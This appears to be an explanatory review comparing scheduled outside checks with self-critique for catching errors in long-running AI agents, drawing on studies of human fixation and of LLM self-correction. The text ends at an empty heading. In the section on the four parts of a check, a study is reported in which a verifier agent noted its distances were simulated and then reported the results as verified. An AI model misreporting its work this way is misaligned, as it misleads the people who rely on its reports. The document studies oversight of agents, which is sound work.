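# Scheduled External Checks and Self-Critique for Catching AI Agent Errors

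## What a check on an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers now give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, often with nobody watching each one, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A check is any review of the agent's work so far that may change what happens next. Either the agent's own model (self-critique) or a reviewer outside the run can do it. A check can happen when the agent asks for one, when a signal triggers it, or at fixed points whether or not anyone suspects an error (a scheduled check). Researchers disagree about which of these arrangements catches mistakes.

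Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding program that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. A trajectory is the full record of one run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divide each step into a thought (the model's reasoning), an action (the command it issues) and an observation (what the command returns). The software-repair runs they collected averaged 28 steps, and the longest runs in their full collection reached 200.

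For example, a coding agent might be given a bug report saying that invoices show the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. At step 3, the agent misreads this as a fault in how the page displays the total, when the fault is in how the program calculates it. Over the next 30 steps, it rewrites the page, writes tests for the new page, and passes them. Each step is competent, but all the tests are based on the same misreading.

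*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that went wrong in a similar way. At step 2, an agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23. Across 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first observable sign came at about step 16. In 57.9% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The runs used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and annotators identified the decisive errors in hindsight.

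### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate that the chance of success falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing about 693.

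The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of the steps before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds well. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. Part of the reason may be that a model is more likely to make errors when its history already contains them. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did no better, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. It is not clear that such reasoning would help the coding agent, whose step 4 is wrong because it follows sensibly from step 3.

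When errors cluster, more runs avoid them entirely, but the remaining runs contain more errors on average. Treating the software figures from Rahman and colleagues as a simple chain implies that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave roughly 25% of 28-step runs error-free, whereas the clustered errors leave about 43%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, similarly describes independent compounding as a useful null model but reports that real outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophic.

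Agents also repair some mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs still solved the task after a first mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, but 19% in computer use. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks. Pass rates on the 20-subtask chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates on the separate subtasks. Some of that gap may come from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later work depends on, so a run can pass without completing every subtask. The 37% is best read as a baseline for an agent that nobody checks and that never corrects itself.

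Another way to limit compounding errors is to make each step easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible pieces to lower the error rate per piece. This suits work whose pieces someone can specify beforehand. It doesn't prevent an agent from misreading a bug report, because that error happens before there is anything to split.

### The four parts of a check

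Every check has a trigger that starts it, a reviewer that carries it out, evidence the reviewer can see, and some power to change the run. For the coding agent, the harness might call a second model at every tenth step, show it the original bug report and the code changes so far, and let it send the agent back to step 3.

Changing any one of these parts can make the check fail. If the trigger is the agent's own doubt, the check may never happen, because nothing in those 30 steps gives the agent a reason to doubt its work. A reviewer that reads only the agent's summary, which already describes the bug as a display fault, will conclude that the work is sound. If the reviewer can only add a comment, the agent may read it and carry on.

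Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. One verifier noted that its distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. These counts are uncertain because a language model labelled the runs, and no one checked whether humans agreed with its labels. The sample also includes only failures, so it leaves out runs in which a good response prevented one.

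### The main methods, sorted by their parts

Surveys usually sort checking methods by where the judgement comes from. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) divides feedback into internal, external, multi-agent and human. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) compares methods by where they keep the state of the work, how they detect errors and what they do on failure. Neither scheme classifies methods by what triggers a check, which is half of what is in dispute here.

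In self-critique, a model judges its own output and names faults in it. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes a standard version, in which the same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several lines of reasoning from one model and takes the answer that most of them reach, without critiquing any of them. Disagreement among the samples can also serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

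Reflection is a pause, during or after a run, in which a model reconsiders its plan or progress. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which one component acts, another scores the attempt, and a third writes down what went wrong for use in the next attempt. On one set of tasks, a hand-written rule started the reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. Applied to the coding agent, that rule would start a reflection at step 31 because of the run's length rather than the misreading.

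External review is a check by a reviewer that does not share the agent's running context, or that brings evidence the agent lacked. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a simple form in which a new session of a model, called a fresh context, reads the finished document or code without the conversation that produced it.

| Method | Usual trigger | Reviewer | Evidence | Power over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
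| Self-critique | A set point, often after a draft | The same model | Its output and the context behind it | Revises the output |
| Self-consistency | A set point, often every question | A count of sampled answers | Agreement among the samples | Selects an answer or raises a warning |
| Reflection | A failure signal, a rule or a planned pause | Usually the same model | The trajectory and any score | Changes the plan or the next attempt |
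| External review | A schedule, a signal, a person or the agent | A fresh session, another model, a program or a person | The work without its history, or new evidence | Anything from advice to a halt |

The table lists the usual triggers, but designers can combine the parts in other ways, such as starting a self-critique on a schedule. Huang had two models stop every three steps to check their own reasoning against a five-point checklist, in the same stream of text as the task. The checklist changed an answer in 1 of 120 runs, so scheduling the self-critique achieved little by itself in that test.

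A scheduled check can also use a different model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a research environment called Station that requires every mature agent to reflect once every 50 time units. The reflection lasts three turns, during which the system replaces the agent's model with GPT-5.5 and instructs it to review the work as an outside human researcher.

An agent can also call in a reviewer itself. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably resolve. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the working model in Anthropic's coding product decides when to consult the advisor. A user can ask for a consultation, but no setting forces or caps the calls. The advisor is a separate model, but it receives the entire conversation,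 including any misreadings by the agent.

In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a separate controller, rather than the agent or a fixed schedule, decides whether to consult an advisor before a step or when progress stalls. The advisor sees the full trajectory but cannot run tools or submit an answer. It can influence the agent only through guidance added to the agent's next instruction or plan.

### Measures and test sets

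Suppose a check examines 100 runs, 20 of which contain a mistake. It flags 25 runs, and 15 of those contain a mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of faulty runs that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, and it drops sharply if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all runs judged correctly, would be misleading here because a check that never flagged anything would score 80%.

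AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits checks that produce a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. The 20 faulty and 80 sound runs make 1,600 pairs, so a check that ranks 1,280 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5.

A check can have high precision and still miss most failures. Zhao and colleagues had a model read runs in progress and predict which ones could no longer succeed. Its flags were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of such runs, even when it could see the task's requirements.

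Detecting an error does not guarantee that it gets fixed. The recovery rate is the share of otherwise failing runs that succeed because of a check, and the disruption rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail because of it. If a check rescues 5 of 20 failing runs and ruins 4 of 80 successful ones, the rates are 25% and 5%, and the net gain is one run. Whether a check helps overall depends on both rates and on how often the agent fails without it. The 30.5% from Rahman and colleagues is a different quantity, since it counts runs that ended up correct without any added check.

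Six test sets recur in this research:

- ALFWorld sets household chores in text form, such as finding a spatula in a drawer.
- AppWorld has 750 tasks in a simulation of nine everyday apps, by the count in *Position* (2026), and the agent operates the apps by writing code.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction.
- HotPotQA contains about 113,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, with questions that draw on several documents.
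- GAIA asks general-assistant questions with short answers, which may take web searches, file reading and calculation.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to fix real issues from projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

A result for one kind of check may not hold for another. A coding agent can run tests and read the errors, while an agent in ALFWorld receives only a signal of whether the task is complete.

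### Who should review, and what should start the review

People disagree about whether an agent can reliably review its own work. Defenders of self-critique argue that the model that did the work has the relevant knowledge and the fullest record of what happened, so prompting it to look again may be enough. Opponents reply that this record also contains the mistake and the reasoning that made it look right, so a reviewer needs either some distance from the record or new evidence.

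The other dispute is about what should trigger a check. An agent that decides when to seek help can save checks for difficult moments, while a schedule also checks sound work. But the agent will only seek help if it doubts its work, and research on fixation, the tendency to keep to a first idea despite available evidence against it, suggests that such doubt often doesn't arise.

Experiments that change the reviewer and the trigger together cannot settle either dispute. Station's reflections, for instance, combine a timetable, a different model and an instruction to take an outsider's view, so a better result would not show which of the three was responsible. In the coding agent's case, the reviewer and the trigger are clearly separate issues. A self-critique forced at step 10 would at least take place, though the model might read the bug report the same way again. If an excellent outside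 reviewer were available on request, the agent could still go from step 3 to step 33 without calling it.

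## The case for outside checks: people who are stuck rarely notice it

A person who has misread a situation interprets later evidence in light of that misreading, so they may never feel the doubt that would lead them to ask for help. Advocates of outside checks conclude that checks must start without waiting for the person to have doubts, and that someone else must do them. Research on people supports the need for another reviewer better than it supports the need to start checks this way. It cannot show by itself that language models get stuck in the same way.

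### Why a wrong plan gives no warning

*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses coffee-making to explain three kinds of error. A person who absent-mindedly puts milk in the machine instead of water has made a slip, because the plan was right but the action was wrong. A person who forgets to make the coffee has had a lapse. A person who boils the water before pouring it into the machine has made a mistake, because they followed their plan, but the plan was wrong.

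People detect errors largely by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. This comparison catches the error with the milk straight away but misses the one with the boiled water, because the person meant to boil it. Blavier and colleagues therefore argue that people can detect their own mistakes only through the results. They must expect a particular result, see the actual one, and connect the difference to what they did. A doctor who has made the wrong diagnosis may fail at the last step by blaming a patient's decline on the severity of the supposed illness.

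Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, set two conditions for calling something a fixation. The person must keep to the wrong judgement for some time, and must have had cues available that could have changed their mind. The second condition separates fixation from a lack of knowledge. The first judgement is often sensible given the early evidence, but the person fails to revise it when new evidence arrives. Garden-path problems make this failure more likely because strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer, and the later cues that point to the right one are usually weaker.

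### Water jars and chess positions

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiments on this in 1942, in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars of fixed sizes. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the target is 100. The solver fills the largest jar, pours off 21 quarts, and then pours off 3 quarts twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solves the next few problems.

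The solvers then get a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without the practice nearly always used the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25, the long method fails but 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised solvers could not find that answer. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. This general reminder to look again helped some of them, but it didn't identify what they were missing, and many kept using the long method.

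The jar experiments show that a practised method can keep people from seeing an easier one. They are weaker evidence that people don't notice being stuck. Someone who uses the long method on the 20-quart problem still gets a correct answer, so there is no error to notice. Someone who can't reach 25 quarts knows they haven't solved the problem.

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) compared what expert chess players said they were doing with what they did. The researchers gave them a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known pattern that took five moves and a less familiar one that took three. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the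 familiar pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move mate, so the problem was not a lack of skill.

These players were already reviewing their own work. They had been clearly told to improve on it and sincerely wanted to, but their first idea still influenced where they looked. A person's report of having searched for alternatives is therefore poor evidence of a real search. An outside trigger alone would probably not have helped these players, since they were already searching. The study had no second reviewer, so it does not show how much one would have helped.

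### Control rooms and operating rooms

David Woods, a researcher on human error, analysed how crews handled simulated nuclear power emergencies in 1984. According to Blavier and colleagues, he found that operators easily caught their own slips in carrying out a plan but needed an outsider to identify a wrong diagnosis. Their summary gives no counts, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a later synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. It found that when someone misread the state of the plant, the correction came primarily from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view.

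This is the most direct evidence for an outside reviewer, but the people who broke the fixation were outsiders only in a loose sense. They were colleagues on the same crew who had come to the problem differently from the stuck operators. It is also unclear what made them look. They may have had a duty to check or walked in at the right moment.

Cook and Woods describe a heart surgery case in which the doctors investigated but still missed the cause. The team was using an electronic controller to give a drug that lowers blood pressure. The controller sounded an alarm because a closed valve was blocking the flow. A physician opened the valve and restarted the controller. Someone had assembled it incorrectly for controlling the flow, so the drug now poured freely into the patient. The controller measured flow by counting drops, and it had no separate drops to count in a continuous stream, so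 it sounded the same alarm as before.

As the patient's blood pressure fell, the physician pressed "off". This cut the power to the controller but did not stop the drug. The team searched for the cause, saw that the controller was off, and ruled it out. They treated the low pressure with the right drugs, and the patient came to no harm. They discovered the cause only when they went to hang a bag of another drug and saw that the first bag was nearly empty.

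The doctors knew something was wrong, and they even looked at the device causing it. But they took "off" to mean that no drug was flowing, and they never tested that belief during their search. A task they were doing for another reason exposed the mistake.

Véronique De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixation in 1990, which *Behind Human Error* summarises:

- In "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. They jump from one action to another without success.
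- In "this and nothing else", people stick to one strategy. They may repeat the same action or recheck the same data several times.
- In "everything is OK", people do not react to a change in their situation, and explain away signs of trouble.

Only the "everything is OK" pattern fully fits the claim that stuck people don't notice they are stuck. The heart surgery case looks more like "everything but that", and the team could see the falling pressure. People in the "this and nothing else" pattern often notice that they are getting no results and carry on anyway. They might well accept help, or ask for it, if someone were available. They need a reviewer with a different idea more than they need an alarm, while a person who thinks everything is fine needs both.

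As remedies, Woods and colleagues suggest adding a person with a different background to the team, having some members form their view separately from the rest, or appointing a critic. They also suggest better displays of what the plant or patient is doing, which would supply new evidence without a new reviewer. They present these as measures that may work in principle; trials of checklists and prompted second looks are separate evidence. They also note that a practitioner whose attention keeps shifting may never form a complete picture of the situation, so interruptions that prevent fixation could cause confusion instead.

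### Doctors in simulated emergencies

In a simulator, researchers can set the correct diagnosis in advance and watch fixation as it happens. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving*, drew on a simulation in which trainee anaesthetists struggled to get air into a patient's lungs. Mucus had blocked the breathing tube, but the signs also fitted bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Some trainees settled on one diagnosis and kept treating it. Others moved through many diagnoses without testing any properly. A third group did better by proposing an explanation, testing it, and dropping it if it failed. These trainees corrected themselves without a fresh reviewer, so getting stuck is not inevitable, even on a problem that makes it likely.

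Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, measured how often 25 doctors in their first year after qualifying made such errors. Two specialists reviewed recordings of 70 simulated emergencies, such as internal bleeding and a narcotic overdose. They found anchoring, which means fixing early on one feature of a case at the expense of the whole, in 75.7% of the sessions. The doctors tended to reach the diagnosis later in sessions with anchoring. The rate of anchoring did not fall significantly over the year, although the doctors' teamwork and leadership improved.

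The doctors still reached the right diagnosis in 57 sessions, or 85.1% by the paper's count. Anchoring delayed the right diagnosis more often than it prevented it. But the doctors had some outside prompting. The actor playing the nurse could ask "what are you thinking?", the patient could ask what was wrong, and one or the other sometimes hinted at another diagnosis. The study had no group without this prompting.

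### The bias blind spot

Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself, suggests that many people who are stuck would not think they needed a check. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow airport travellers. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how bias could have affected those ratings. In another study, people saw bias in a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result but not in their own similar explanation.

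Emily Pronin's later work offers a reason. People look for their own biases by examining their thoughts and motives, where bias is hard to detect, but they judge other people's bias by behavior. Someone can therefore search their own mind honestly and still wrongly conclude that they are not biased.

Warning people about a bias does not reliably remove it. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe experiments on hindsight bias in which people estimated how likely an event had been. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't, even when researchers had warned them about the bias and told them to ignore the outcome.

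The blind-spot studies measured opinions about bias, not whether people ask for help when they need it, so they support an outside trigger only indirectly. Their findings also apply to reviewers. A colleague may see the flaw in someone else's diagnosis but be just as confident in a flawed diagnosis of their own.

### How much people catch on their own

People catch many of their errors, including some errors of planning. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviews two experiments in which 16 people thought aloud while working. In the first, by Carl Martin Allwood in 1984, people solving statistics problems caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method and 52% of their errors in the method itself. That gap is consistent with the case for outside checks, although people still caught about half of their errors in method.

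The second experiment fits that case less well. In 1987, Antonio Rizzo and colleagues had people search a database, and the participants caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. The mistakes they made while reasoning through unfamiliar problems are the closest match to a misdiagnosis. They missed 18% of these in the first condition and 32% in the second. They missed 16% of their slips and lapses in the first condition and 5% in the second, so the difference in the first condition was only two percentage points.

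People usually caught the reasoning mistakes because a result looked odd, which fits the argument that mistakes show up only through their outcomes. A database makes this fairly easy because each search returns something to inspect. Most of the errors were probably also too brief to count as fixations. People can notice far fewer errors when their work gives little feedback. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were missed doses, which produce no odd result to inspect.

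Alexander's study used reports of airline incidents. Of 1,091 reports, 245 involved a specific error and explained how it came to light. In the 224 cases that identified who caught the error, air traffic controllers caught 52.7%, the person who made it caught 24%, and another crew member caught 18.8%. Other ground staff caught the rest. People caught 14.0% of their own slips, 25.9% of their lapses and 18.9% of their mistakes. The three types of error did not differ significantly in who caught them, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp contrast in the nuclear studies.

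Alexander points out that pilots seem to correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens. The sample consists of the slips they didn't correct in time, so these figures are not rates of self-detection. The large share that controllers detected shows what an outside monitor can add in these cases. Controllers watch aircraft as part of their job, whether or not a pilot has doubts.

The reports also contain some of the better evidence about triggers. In the 120 cases where someone in the cockpit caught the error, routine checks accounted for 30.8% of the catches and checks prompted by suspicion for 15.0%. A routine check does not depend on the pilot's doubt, but the pilot still carries it out, so here an outside trigger worked with an inside reviewer. These figures don't show how much more effective the routine checks were, because pilots may make many more of them.

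### The problem of hindsight

Researchers who write case studies of fixation acknowledge that hindsight can distort their analysis. An analyst who knows how an accident ended also knows which cue mattered, and can easily overestimate how obvious it was at the time. Woods and Cook cite a 1991 study in which anaesthetists rated descriptions of patient care as substandard if the case ended badly, but rated the same care as up to standard if the outcome was neutral.

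The problem affects the definition of fixation, because fixation requires cues that could have changed the person's mind. In the heart surgery case, a metal shield hid the shrinking bag, a sensor blocked the view of the drops, and the alarm implied that nothing was flowing. One could reasonably blame the device's design instead of the team's fixation. If so, a better display might have helped more than another doctor looking at the same misleading one. Some signs that conflict with a diagnosis are also false alarms, which a good practitioner should ignore.

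Accident cases also leave out the people who doubted their first reading and corrected it in time, so they can show how fixation works but not how often it happens. The chess study avoids the hindsight problem because the researchers knew the better move beforehand, but they chose the position because it was misleading, so the study can't show how often fixation happens either.

### A trial of a misleading handover

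If people get trapped by an early impression, giving them a misleading one should slow them down. Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan tested this in *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency* (2025), a randomised trial with 34 doctors who had recently passed a diploma in anaesthesia. Each doctor took over a simulated patient whose oxygen level began to fall after 120 seconds because mucus had blocked the breathing tube. Seventeen doctors received a handover note describing the patient as previously healthy, and the other 17 received one describing poorly controlled asthma, which suggested bronchospasm as the cause.

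The note made no detectable difference. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups (p = 0.66). Twelve doctors with the neutral note considered the correct diagnosis at some point, as did nine with the asthma note, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The simulation's time limit makes the main result less informative. The researchers timed the diagnosis from when the oxygen level began to fall, and the simulation stopped at 360 seconds, so the longest possible time was 240 seconds. The median in each group was also 240 seconds, which means at least half of each group did not reach the diagnosis any earlier. The trial could not have detected any further delay the asthma note might have caused among those doctors. The researchers had planned for an average of 120 seconds and a difference of 15 seconds, so the scenario was much harder than they expected.

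The trial is still evidence that a bad briefing does not fully explain the fixation. Examiners, who did not know which note each doctor had received, saw doctors fixate on a single diagnosis in both groups. Only 13 of the 34 removed the blocked tube, the step that would have saved the patient. After the scenario, eight doctors with the neutral note and nine with the asthma note still gave bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis. Many of these doctors got stuck without any misleading note and stayed stuck until time ran out. The trial did not test whether a colleague arriving partway through would have ended the fixation.

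## The case for self-critique: the model already has what it needs

An agent that has misread its task may still have everything it needs to find the mistake. The coding agent in the earlier example had the bug report in its context throughout, as well as every file it opened. Defenders of self-critique argue that such an agent only needs to review this information again, and that adding a second system would cost more without providing new knowledge. The early experiments behind this view relied on more outside help than their main results suggested. Training has since strengthened the case, though much of the improvement comes from models learning not to change correct answers.

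### Why a second look might be enough

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. If checking is also easier for language models, a model that often fails to produce the right answer might still recognise a wrong one.

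A model may also know more than its first answer shows. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a strong model can often complete part of a mathematical proof when it has the rest, even if it can't write the whole proof. A first draft could similarly give the model something to build on.

The agent also already has the task's context, which an outside reviewer must either receive in full or work without. A reviewer who lacks it may object to choices the agent had good reasons for. Self-critique needs only one model and a few extra prompts.

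### How Self-Refine works

*Self-Refine* put this idea into practice in 2023. One of its examples is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N:

1. The first prompt asks for the program, and the model writes a loop that adds the numbers one at a time.
2. The second prompt shows the model some examples of good feedback and asks it to criticise its draft. The model replies that the loop is slow and that a formula would be faster.
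3. The third prompt returns the draft with the feedback, and the model rewrites the program using the formula N(N + 1)/2.

The second and third steps repeat until the feedback meets a stopping condition, up to four times. Each new prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticisms so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. For instance, the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes different measures. In the dialogue task, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 74.6% of cases and its original reply in 25.4%, which counts as a gain of 49.2 points. That gain is the gap between two shares of the same comparison, so it doesn't mean that the model succeeded on an extra 49% of tasks.

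Specific feedback worked best. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback.

Self-critique barely improved maths scores, with GPT-4 rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong. The models couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong, though they could fix some of them once the errors were pointed out.

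### What Reflexion relied on

Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion, a system that lets an agent retry a task after writing down what went wrong. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that had a lamp on it, walked to a different desk, and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. After failing, it wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should go there first. The system reset the room, and the agent succeeded on its second attempt.

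The agent wrote these lessons itself, but it usually learned that it had failed from something outside the model:

- In the ALFWorld household tasks, the simulation signalled when a task was complete. The hand-written rule described earlier, which catches loops and overlong runs, started each reflection. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts.
- On HotPotQA questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one and reported whether they matched. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it could search Wikipedia. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could never spoil a right answer.
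- In programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and a computer ran them. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%.

The programming result is the closest to self-critique, because the model wrote the tests. But running them still produced new evidence, and the method depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, and 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

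Shinn and colleagues also tested the effects of tests and reflection separately, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, because it could not tell whether its program was correct and made harmful edits. It solved 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. The eight-point gain is only four problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reflection was useful once the tests had exposed a failure.

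Reflection did not help on WebShop, where the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving. Its reflections on failed shopping trips weren't useful. Reflexion's successes on other tasks mostly support a combined arrangement, in which something outside the model detects the failure and the model works out what to do about it.

### Taking away the right answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the early gains depended on knowing the right answer. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again. In one version, a program stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotPotQA.

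| Model and test | First answer | Self-critique that stops at the right answer | Two rounds of unaided self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

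Every gain turned into a loss when the model was no longer stopped at the right answer. Stopping there protects correct answers from revision, and on a multiple-choice test it also rules out an option each time the model is wrong. Without that protection, GPT-3.5 changed more right maths answers to wrong ones than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, asking it to review an answer seems to have pushed it towards other plausible-sounding options.

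The size of the loss varied a lot. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, while GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, or to 91.0% with a differently worded prompt. GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, so its fall of 6.5 points was a net loss of 13 correct answers.

Accurate models have little to gain from self-critique. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right the first time, and self-critique has a recovery rate *r* and a disruption rate *d*, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*. This is positive only if *r*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, *a* is 0.955, so the recovery rate would have to be more than 21 times the disruption rate.

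Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task asked for a sentence containing a long list of given concepts, and self-critique had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without critique. Adding self-critique then lowered the score to 75.1.

### When checking really is easier

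*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research published up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. It found no sound evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been trained on large numbers of examples. The main difficulty was finding the error, since models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable feedback on it.

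The survey also identifies tasks that suit self-critique unusually well. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately, which is easier than writing the list. It can also easily check that a sentence contains five required words. Misreading a bug report is a different kind of error, because the agent has no list of items to check. Kamoi and colleagues add that most of these studies used simple feedback prompts, so better prompts might improve the results.

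In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) directly tested the claim about checking. They had GPT-4 propose and criticise solutions for up to 15 rounds on puzzles that a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to stack blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscure names for the objects and actions.

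| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 checks its own answers | A program says whether each answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The colouring result is striking because a program can easily check a colouring. GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings it saw, so it replaced good answers with worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

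Blocksworld is the exception, because self-critique raised GPT-4's score there by 15 points. It helped only in the version with familiar words, though the other version poses the same kind of problem. Stechly and colleagues argue that a problem's theoretical difficulty may not matter for a model that works more by recalling similar text than by reasoning. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But the comparison does show that a task can be easy for a program to check and hard for a model.

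### Training a model to correct itself

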